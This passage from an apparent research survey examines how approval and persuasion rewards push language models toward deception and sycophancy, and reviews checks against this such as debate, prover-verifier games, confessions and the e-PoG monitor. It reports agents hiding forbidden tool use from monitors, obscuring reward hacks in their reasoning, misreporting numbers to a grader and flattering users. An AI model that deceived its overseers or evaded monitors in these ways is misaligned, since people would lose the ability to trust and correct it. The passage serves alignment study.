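The paper reports that disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, but from a low rate. The table shows the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Flagged behavior | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
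| Populist language in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Most rates of deception rose, but deception and popularity did not always rise together. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell even though the posts became more popular. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches won almost no additional contests, yet misrepresentation in them rose from 0.9% to 1.4%.

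The largest increase is also hard to explain by the audience's taste for falsehood alone. If a false post always beat an accurate one, choosing the better of two drafts would raise the share of false posts from 1.7% to at most 3.3% among the winners. A model that reproduced the winners' mix would stay at that level, but Qwen reached 4.8%. Training may have taught it to write more specific posts without making it more careful about the details. One flagged post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 where the source article gave "at least 78", an error unlikely to have won many votes.

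In the one case El and Zou tested with real people, participants also preferred the trained model, choosing the trained Llama's pitches over the original's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The experiment thus supports the claim that approval rose while accuracy fell slightly in most settings. It did not test whether people became worse at spotting errors. The models had the product descriptions and articles in their prompts, so some false statements contradicted information they had, but El and Zou did not measure the models' beliefs.

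In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed only the agents' written instructions, not their weights. Pairs of AI agents competed for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent had private information about its own abilities, costs and deadlines. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions once. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the bids, and the auditor, who could compare the bids with the private facts.

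The six models initially made at least one deceptive claim in 84% to 94% of single-round bidding sessions where the instructions did not mention deception. After the rewrite, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%. Both measures also rose for the other models.

Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, but they did not test whether it is one. A single rewrite does not show whether deception, once common, would resist rare alternatives. The results also do not show that deception caused the additional wins, because an agent that reviews a session can improve its pitch in many ways. Explicit permission to deceive, without any rewriting, increased deception but improved win rates little or not at all.

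Agents instructed to look for honest strategies when rewriting their prompts also won often, and Gemini won every contest with these instructions. These agents still deceived. Deception appeared in a smaller share of their turns, but the auditor counted more deceptive claims per session from Gemini and Kimi than from agents without the instructions. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a truthful bidder would have lost.

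The study offers some evidence about whether models believe what they state. The agents' prompts included their true abilities. When asked to assess their own statements, the agents that had rewritten their instructions without special guidance identified every statement the auditor had called deceptive. This shows that capable models can make claims they will also classify as false. The study doesn't show whether approval training creates this behavior, because it involved no training.

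### Training for persuasion

Approval is an indirect measure of what an audience believes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) rewarded changes in belief directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, almost 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with language models instructed to persuade them. The researchers measured each person's opinion before and after the conversation, then used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

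The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. They fine-tuned open models on about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations. They also tried a method that left the weights unchanged, in which a separate reward model, trained on more than 56,000 conversations, predicted how much each possible reply would change the person's opinion. The system then sent the reply with the highest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates.

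| Method, tested on open models | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies with a reward model | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |

Selecting for belief change therefore reduced accuracy, while imitating successful conversations improved it. The difference was larger between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers could not observe how OpenAI's training of the two versions differed, so this comparison does not show which part of the training was responsible.

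False claims may have been a byproduct of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also had no positive association with persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. The amount of information did predict persuasion. Across prompting strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

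The amount of information cannot explain the whole effect of the reward model. Selection added about 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models, which at that rate would account for only 0.35 of the 2.3 points, so the reward model must also have favored other qualities of a reply.

These experiments show that, with real people as the audience, the reward for changing beliefs can rise while accuracy falls. The researchers did not measure whether participants became worse at spotting errors, or whether the models represented their false claims as false. They also instructed the models to persuade, whereas prompts in ordinary approval training are usually requests for help.

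The byproduct explanation adds a possibility that the threshold G / (G + L) does not cover. If true and false claims persuade equally well, neither has an advantage, but rewarding a system for persuasion does not discourage errors as it makes more claims. In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, models made 22.1 factual claims per conversation, and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with overall averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. This amounts to about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about 0.9 overall, although the evidence does not show that any of the inaccurate claims made the models more persuasive.

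## How well evaluators check, and experiments that improve checking

Every deterrent described so far depends on how often a check exposes a false answer and how much effort the check takes. Wen and colleagues could measure how often checks exposed false answers about programs because a full set of tests showed whether each program worked. Research proposals, plans and long arguments often have no such tests, so the only standard is the opinion of experts, who can also be wrong.

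### Experts judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well people and language models judge proposals for AI safety research. Its benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, and each pair is labeled with the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred. The ten researchers who supplied the judgments had six months to four years of experience in the field.

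Baig and colleagues gave four researchers each question with three proposals for answering it. The researchers scored the proposals alone, taking 90 minutes for every five questions. They then spent 60 minutes discussing those questions with a partner and revised their scores. This comes to ten minutes per proposal for each researcher. All 45 questions took 90 hours of expert time, or about an hour for each pair that ended up in the benchmark.

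At first the researchers hardly agreed. When one preferred the first of two proposals for the same question, a researcher from the other discussion pair shared that preference 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not raise this figure, which was 49% afterward. But when the first researcher reported strong confidence, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after it. Researchers reported strong confidence in only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale, and they estimate agreement on that benchmark at 77%.

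Agreement is not the same as accuracy. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers each identify it with probability p and make independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53% then corresponds to 62% accuracy, and agreement of 77% to 87% accuracy. If researchers in the field share a mistaken preference, their true accuracy is lower.

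The best of 19 language models, Claude Fable 5, chose the labeled proposal in 60% of pairs. The others scored as low as 41%, and none did clearly better or worse than guessing. With only 92 pairs, even the best score is weak evidence of skill, because the luckiest of 19 models guessing independently would typically score about 60%. Fable 5 may still have some ability, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it did more reasoning. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agentic work.

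Some of the models' mistakes would be easy for a sender to exploit. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also favored proposals that closely answered the question, although the instructions told them not to focus on how closely a proposal did so. On the 18 pairs where both proposals addressed the same question, accuracy rose by 17 points when Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt. If a developer used such a model to provide reward, a proposal could gain approval by echoing the question.

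A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that ten minutes per proposal, and the small amount of text the models generated, were too little for a considered judgment. That is a fair criticism if the benchmark is meant to measure experts at their best, but its conditions are fairly realistic, and even generous, for measuring how well they check under time pressure.

A hasty second check can be worse than none, because it can overturn a correct verdict. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, posted in November 2026, a researcher who posts as peralice (2026) described skimming test runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2's account of its work was so plausible that the grader seemed to be wrong. Closer inspection showed that the grader was right: the model had reported numbers that differed from those in its code, and the difference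 mattered. This is a single anecdote from a post its author calls tentative.

### Why users stop checking

Unlike paid raters, whose job is to check answers, ordinary users can stop checking. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models users who keep their strategy as long as enough answers satisfy them and reconsider it when errors accumulate. In a signaling game, however, users notice only the errors that fail to persuade them, so a model that misleads well gives them little reason to resume checking.

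Hila argues that delegation which suits each individual can create a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does worse than if all had checked. Suppose three people rely on similar answers. The effort of checking lowers a person's payoff by 3, but checking also raises that person's payoff by 2 and each of the others' by 1, because errors become known. Someone who checks alone ends up 1 worse off, but if all three check, each ends up 1 better off. Hila proposes institutional norms that commit people to checking, much like the fixed audit rate in the checking game. The argument is theoretical and includes no measurements of how quickly users give up checking.

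### AI critics

An AI critic makes answers easier to check by pointing the evaluator to possible faults. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained one for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases, and it caught more bugs than the reviewers. It also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

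A critic thus raises both the detection probability and the rate of false alarms. In the checking game, false alarms did the most damage when the rater decided case by case. The critic also has to be better than the evaluator at finding the relevant kind of fault, and the results from TASTE suggest that critics did not yet meet this condition for research proposals in August 2026.

### Training answers to be checkable

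A developer can also change the answers so that the same check catches more errors. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed prover–verifier games for this purpose in 2021. A prover writes solutions, and a weaker verifier learns to tell right ones from wrong ones.

Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller verifier rated as convincing. The prover earned reward for correct solutions in its helpful role and for wrong ones in its sneaky role. The researchers then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the cycle. Each round gave the verifier more convincing wrong solutions to learn from, so the helpful prover increasingly had to write solutions that the sneaky prover could not easily imitate.

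As training went on, human judges with little time also became more accurate on the helpful solutions. They became less accurate on the sneaky ones, which shows that the method trains a skilled deceiver too. When Kirchner and colleagues instead trained a model only to be correct, its solutions became harder for people to judge.

The helpful prover's solutions were more legible, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes splitting the work between two models. One learns to solve problems, and the other learns to rewrite the solutions so that they are easier to check but give the same answers.

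In the checking game, these methods reduce the effort a check takes and raise the detection probability, but they don't change the penalty. They also need problems with known answers so that the developer can tell which role a solution fits. It is uncertain whether legibility learned on such problems carries over to tasks without known answers, where evaluators need it most.

### Making an opponent find the flaw

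*AI Safety via Debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes giving the work of checking to a second model. Two models argue for different answers before a judge, and each is rewarded when the judge sides with it. A debater that finds a flaw in its opponent's case wins, so debaters are rewarded for finding flaws in a way that the rater in the checking game was not.

An opponent who knows where an argument goes wrong can greatly reduce how much of it the judge has to check. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, divided into ten parts, each with ten sections of ten steps. The opponent names the faulty part, then the faulty section, then the faulty step, and the judge has to examine only that step.

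Most experiments have used reading tasks like the one in Wen and colleagues' study. Akbir Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), hid the passage from the judges and let the debaters quote from it. Human judges reached 88% accuracy and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without debate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), tested model judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate consistently beat consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. But debate improved on the judge answering alone mainly when the judge lacked information that the debaters had. Results were mixed on mathematics and other tasks without that gap.

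Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael made the comparison closest to approval training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). The judge became more accurate as models learned to win debates, but not as other models learned to persuade the same kind of judge without an opponent. Training without an opponent, called consultancy training, is essentially approval training, so the presence of an opponent seems to account for the difference.

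Later work has moved to questions on which people already hold opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Participants were more accurate after an AI debate than after advice from a single model. The gain was larger for people who already held mainstream views than for skeptics.

All of this assumes that the opponent can find the flaw. *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can prevent this by building an argument with so many plausible steps that nobody, including the debater, knows which one is wrong. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false but not know which step to attack. If a 200-step argument contains one hidden error and the opponent can examine only 20 steps thoroughly, it finds the error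 one time in ten. A judge who accepts any argument in which nobody has found a flaw will then approve the false one nine times in ten.

Telling judges to distrust any long argument would also defeat honest answers to hard questions. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras propose a different rule in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other assigns each a probability of being true instead of naming the false one. They prove that an honest debater can then win without needing much more computation than its opponent. The proof requires stable arguments, meaning roughly that small errors in those probabilities do not change the conclusion. This is a serious restriction because many real arguments depend on a chain of steps in which one small error invalidates the conclusion.

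### An agent, a monitor and a verifier

An agent's record of its work gives a critic something more definite to examine than an argument does. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* uses such records in e-PoG, a method that trains a monitor alongside the agent. The agent carries out a task and receives a reward based on the part of its work that the evaluator sees. The monitor reads the full record and either describes a deception or reports that it found none. A verifier, a language model that does not change during training, then scores the report.

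With a perfect verifier, the score V depends on a constant c:

- +c if the monitor correctly exposes a deception.
- 0 if it correctly reports that there is none.
- −c if it makes a false or unsupported accusation, or misses a deception.

The monitor's payoff is V. The agent's payoff is its visible reward minus λV, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the equilibrium, the monitor makes the best possible report on every record that could occur, and the agent does as well as it can against that monitor.

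This solves a problem from the checking game, where a rater stops checking once bluffs become rare. Here, reading the record does not reduce the monitor's payoff. When the agent is honest, a correct report of no deception scores 0 and an invented accusation scores −c, so the monitor has no reason to stop checking or to invent accusations. The developer pays for the computation instead, even when there is no deception to find.

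The main theorem says that every equilibrium is honest if the verifier is perfect, at least one of the truly best policies is honest, and every deceptive policy satisfies

expected penalty > extra net evaluation error

The right-hand side measures how much more the evaluator's errors favor the deceptive policy than the best honest one. In the model by Lang and colleagues, this difference let a worse policy win.

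In their software-installation example, the agent hid failed CUDA installations, which happened on half of all runs, and its work looked on average 1.5 better than it was. Honest logging looked exactly as good as it was. If the monitor exposes every hidden failure, the agent loses an average of λc/2 per run, so the condition requires λc to exceed 3. A λc above 2 would be enough to make honest logging the better choice for the agent, because hiding failures had 0.5 less true value and so looked only 1 better than honest logging.

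### When the verifier makes mistakes

Real verifiers make mistakes, so the second theorem allows for an error ε, the largest gap over all possible reports between the verifier's expected score and the perfect score. Honesty can persist if ε is less than c/2 and the penalties are large enough.

The limit of c/2 comes from honest runs. Suppose c is 1 and ε is 0.4. A correct report that nothing is wrong should score 0 but might score as low as −0.4. A false accusation should score −1 but might score as high as −0.6. The correct report still scores higher. If ε is 0.6, those scores become −0.6 and −0.4, and the monitor could gain by accusing honest agents. Deceptive runs can tolerate larger errors, because the correct and incorrect reports should score 2 points apart instead of 1.

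An error below the limit still raises the penalty that the theorem requires. With ε at 0.4c, exposing a hidden CUDA failure might score only 0.6c, and the theorem's margin takes off another 0.4c. If successful runs look the same under both policies, λc must then exceed 15 instead of 3. The required penalty in this worst case grows without bound as ε approaches c/2.

To keep the error down, the monitor has to quote the suspect behavior, quote the evidence and explain how the evidence supports the accusation. A simple text search checks that both quotations appear in the record. The verifier then reasons about whether the evidence supports the accusation, which is easier than judging the whole run.

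The table gives results from one test task, where the agent answers questions and can use a forbidden tool that supplies the correct answers. It compares the full design with versions that lack one part.

| Verifier | Valid accusations rejected | Invalid accusations approved | Questions on which the agent used the forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design, Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Full design, Gemma-3-4B | 24.3% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
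| No text search | 2.5% | 50.6% | 99.9% |
| No written reasoning | 87.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The version without a text search caught 97.5% of deceptions, more than any other design, but the agent still cheated on nearly every question. The verifier also approved half of all invalid accusations, so an honest agent could expect frequent penalties too, and penalties deter cheating only to the extent that honest agents avoid them.

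A wrong verdict is off by 2c, so the researchers estimate ε as 2c times the error rate, which reaches the limit of c/2 at an error rate of 25%. Both full designs meet this limit, though Gemma only narrowly. But these are average error rates, while ε in the theorem is the worst error on any single input. If the verifier always misjudged one unusual kind of deception, ε would be 2c however rare that kind was, and training would favor it. The measured error rates therefore do not establish that the theorem applies.

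The researchers argue that when task rewards lie between 0 and 1, any penalty weight λ above 1 cancels any gain from deceiving. This holds when every deception is caught and given the full score of 1. With the Gemma verifier, the system caught 75.7% of deceptions, so λ would have to exceed about 1.32 to cancel the largest possible gain.

### How e-PoG performed

The experiments used three small language models as agents: Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Each was first trained on task reward alone, which in most cases taught it to cheat. On SearchQA, a question-answering task, this training raised use of a forbidden tool from less than 1% of questions to nearly all of them. In WebShop, the agent had to buy products that matched instructions without using two restricted tools. In a role-playing task, the agent had made a hidden mistake or was pursuing a hidden goal, and a user asked about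 it. GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether the replies were deceptive, and agreed with human judges on 93.3% of a sample of 480.

The table compares training on task reward alone, training with a critic that does not learn, and e-PoG.

| Agent and training | Deceptive replies, role-playing | SearchQA success without cheating | WebShop success without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, task reward | 93.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
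| Gemma-3-4B, fixed critic | 60.4% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, e-PoG | 6.3% | 38.2% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, task reward | 76.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, fixed critic | 22.4% | 0.0% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, e-PoG | 9.4% | 46.8% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, task reward | 30.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, fixed critic | 96.6% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, e-PoG | 7.2% | 47.4% | 85.9% |

Compared with the strongest alternative for each agent, e-PoG reduced deceptive replies by 26.0 percentage points on average. It raised honest success by an average of 15.3 points in SearchQA and 39.8 in WebShop. The WebShop gains ranged from 64.1 points for Qwen3-4B to 5.4 for Qwen3-8B, the largest agent, for which a critic that never learned did almost as well.

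Qwen3-8B did far worse in role-playing with the same critic than with no critic. Training against a different fixed monitor, which only gave a verdict, shows how this can happen. Deception fell at first, then rose sharply as the agent found replies that the monitor missed and the reward reinforced them. One agent that secretly earned commissions on expensive brands claimed to recommend them for their quality. Another admitted a mistake but presented a malicious act as an accident. With the fixed critic in SearchQA, Qwen3-4B used the forbidden tool and passed the result off as an ordinary search on 48.5% of questions, compared with 7.4% after training on task reward alone. Google saw a similar shift toward concealment when it accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning.

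e-PoG therefore keeps the detection probability from falling as the agent adapts, and it attaches a penalty to each detection. It does nothing to raise the reward for admitting a mistake. In role-playing, the honest agents still scored lower with the reward model than the agents that had trained on task reward alone. Without the penalty, the old incentive would return.

The researchers also tested whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, by replacing Qwen3-8B's monitor with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. The results were about the same, with 5.6% deceptive replies and 85.2% honest success in WebShop, although the weaker monitor usually needed more training. The verifier was still Qwen3-8B, so part of the supervision came from a model as capable as the agent.

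A larger limitation is the choice of tasks. Using a forbidden tool leaves a plain trace in the record, as does a hidden goal assigned by the prompt, so a monitor that can read the record has most of what it needs. A subtle flaw in a proof or a weakness in a research proposal can be hard to recognize even when the record is complete. e-PoG lets the evaluator see what the agent did, but the experiments provide little evidence about faults that nobody can see in the full record.

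### Rating answers after the consequences

Some facts that are hard to check in advance become obvious later. A shopper cannot easily tell whether an assistant is right that a television supports a certain format, but will find out after plugging it in. In *RLHS* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues had evaluators give their ratings at that later point. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, so they used a language model to simulate what happened after the user acted on the advice, and the evaluator gave a rating after seeing the simulated outcome.

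Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but made the advice less useful. Satisfaction and usefulness both rose when the ratings came after the simulated outcome. In a study with real people, users of the assistant trained on these later ratings were more satisfied and more likely to get what they wanted.

The method raises the detection probability without asking the evaluator to investigate anything. Suppose a false promise gets a reward of 1 if the buyer believes it and 0 if the buyer learns the truth, while an honest "no" gets 0.2. If buyers rate the answer immediately and never learn the truth before rating, the false promise gets five times the reward of the honest "no". If 85% of buyers learn the truth before they rate the answer, the false promise's average reward falls to 0.15, which is less than the honest "no" gets.

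The method depends heavily on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulation wrongly treats the television as supporting the format, as the assistant claimed, the simulated buyer will be pleased and the false claim will still be rewarded. The method also works only for harm that appears within the simulated period. A security hole in a program may cause no harm for years, and a person who takes bad advice may never learn that better advice was available.

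### Rewarding a confession separately

The remaining quantity is the reward for admission. In the coding example, a model had to either hand in a broken program or admit failure, so every admission gave up a chance of approval. Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI removed that choice in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). Their model first gives its answer, then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. The report earns reward only for honesty and does not affect the reward for the answer.

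This lowers the standard that the check has to meet. Suppose a model hands in broken code, and a judge gives the confession a reward of 1 if it seems honest. A false denial seems honest unless the judge detects it, which happens with probability d. A true confession seems honest unless the judge wrongly rejects it, which happens with probability f. The model does better by confessing whenever

d > f

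A judge who detects 30% of false denials and rejects 10% of true confessions is accurate enough for confessing to earn more approval than lying. In the original coding example, where the model submitted an admission instead of a program and rejected code earned a reward of 0, a rater had to catch 80% of broken programs.

Joglekar and colleagues applied the method to a version of GPT-5 and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases. This figure depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often it then fails to confess. If it misbehaves in half of all cases, it confesses to more than 90% of its violations, but if it misbehaves in 10%, it fails to confess to nearly half of them. The researchers attribute most of the missed confessions to the model not recognizing that it had done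 anything wrong. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* raises this difficulty as an objection, since a confession can reveal only what the model recognizes as a fault.

Confession training also leaves the reward for the misleading answer unchanged, so the model still has an incentive to hand in a broken program. A developer who reads the confessions could use them to find and correct bad behavior, but if a confession ever lowers the reward for the answer it describes, the model again has an incentive not to confess.

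## Evidence from deployed models and production training runs

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that accidentally penalized a model for admitting to shortcuts. The developers meant to penalize the shortcuts themselves, also called reward hacks, such as exploiting a weak test instead of solving the task. But the penalty applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model lost reward for discussing a shortcut.

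### A penalty on admission

The measurements come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). Google took them from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
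| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the features associated with them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Hacking-related terms fell much more, which suggests that the model often still mentioned a shortcut but used fewer or vaguer words. A developer who counted only those terms would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming rare.

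A small example with invented rewards shows why this can happen. An honest attempt earns 0.4 on average. A shortcut earns 0.9, but mentioning it subtracts 0.3, leaving 0.6. A silent shortcut earns 0.5 more than an honest attempt however large the penalty is, because the penalty applies only when the model mentions the shortcut. In the coding example from the first section, subtracting 0.1 from the reward for admitting failure would similarly raise the detection rate needed to deter broken code from 80% to 90%.

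Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This makes it less likely that mentions declined because the shortcuts had become routine, and it supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline.

Google's run is weaker evidence about the shortcuts themselves. Shortcuts often become more common when training rewards passing a flawed test, so the 26% rise might have happened without the penalty. A single run also doesn't show how much the figures would vary if Google repeated it, and a small model may respond differently from a large one. To separate these causes, researchers would need several runs that differ only in the penalty, or a way to measure each training pressure directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method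 of the second kind, which identifies the pressures that changed how often a trait appears.

Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The reasoning is useful to a monitor only as long as the model gains nothing by leaving things out.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

A change to the reward at OpenAI affected how a model treated hundreds of millions of users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened.

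In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail about the training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes to how the model used memory and more recent data.

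Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how adding a signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If the ratings carry 10% of the total weight, the candid answer leads by 0.15. At 30% it leads by 0.05, and above 40% the flattering answer wins. Raising the weight from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 2.7, even though the candid answer still gets the higher reward (using the odds formula from the section on mathematical models, with β = 0.1).

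Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of its abilities and behavior. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model, had not been explicitly asked to look for it, but some reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off. Despite these reports, OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

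The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both measured much the same thing. The test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. If users approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will do well in such a test whether or not its answers have improved. Asking more users would give a more precise estimate of their approval but would not expose this flaw. Expert testing was the only check OpenAI describes that was both independent of users' approval and able to detect the problem.

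OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and had decided by Sunday that the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality can now block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users volunteer to try models early. For training, it planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the checking game, these changes correspond to adding checks whose errors differ from those in the reward.

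The two accounts are unusually frank, but they do not isolate the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the weights of the signals or the results of training without the thumbs-up data. The episode also involved more than misleading answers. Users can enjoy an extravagant compliment without believing it, in which case it has not misled them, and encouragement to act on impulse can do harm without changing what anyone believes.

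### Do users prefer flattery?

The best evidence on why approval favored such answers comes from later experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which studied advice about personal conflicts, where there is often no fact to look up. The researchers first found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

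The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Participant's rating | First imagined dispute study | Second imagined dispute study | Real conflict, live chat |
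|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the flattering model more and became more convinced that they were right. Those who were told that the reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who were told it came from a person, but it influenced both groups' judgment of the dispute about equally.

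Participants also did not seem to recognize whether their adviser was flattering or critical. They rated both kinds of model as equally objective (Stanford, 2026). One possible reason is that the models rarely said outright that users were right. When asked about a man who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model replied in neutral, academic language that his actions seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

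The preference is large enough to matter in training. If a developer rescaled the quality ratings from the live chat to run from 0 to 1 and used them as the reward, the flattering answer would score about 0.08 higher, and training with β at 0.1 would roughly double its odds. In a letter to *Science* quoted by Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University called sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on signals from users.

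This estimate probably exaggerates the advantage of flattery over a good candid answer. In the live study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025 preprint) instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many people would rate a hostile adviser poorly even if they valued honest criticism. The researchers had no neutral version for comparison, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. They also measured whether participants said they would return, not whether participants did.

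The comparison with human advice is also difficult because Reddit users who vote on strangers' disputes may be harsher than a friend or a counselor would be. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, a reply to Meng, the researchers agree that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI in several roles that call for different amounts of support. The choice of baseline affects how excessive the models' support appears, but not the experimental finding that people rated the flattering version higher.

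### Votes on public leaderboards

Companies also compete publicly for users' approval. Chatbot Arena, the source of some of the votes discussed earlier, ranks models by how often visitors prefer their answers. A high rank is good publicity, so the votes can influence a developer even if it never trains on them.

In August 2024 the site's researchers Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang published *Does Style Matter?*, an analysis of how presentation affects the rankings. They added answer length and the use of headings, lists and bold type to the statistical model behind the rankings. Length had by far the largest effect. After they adjusted for style, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

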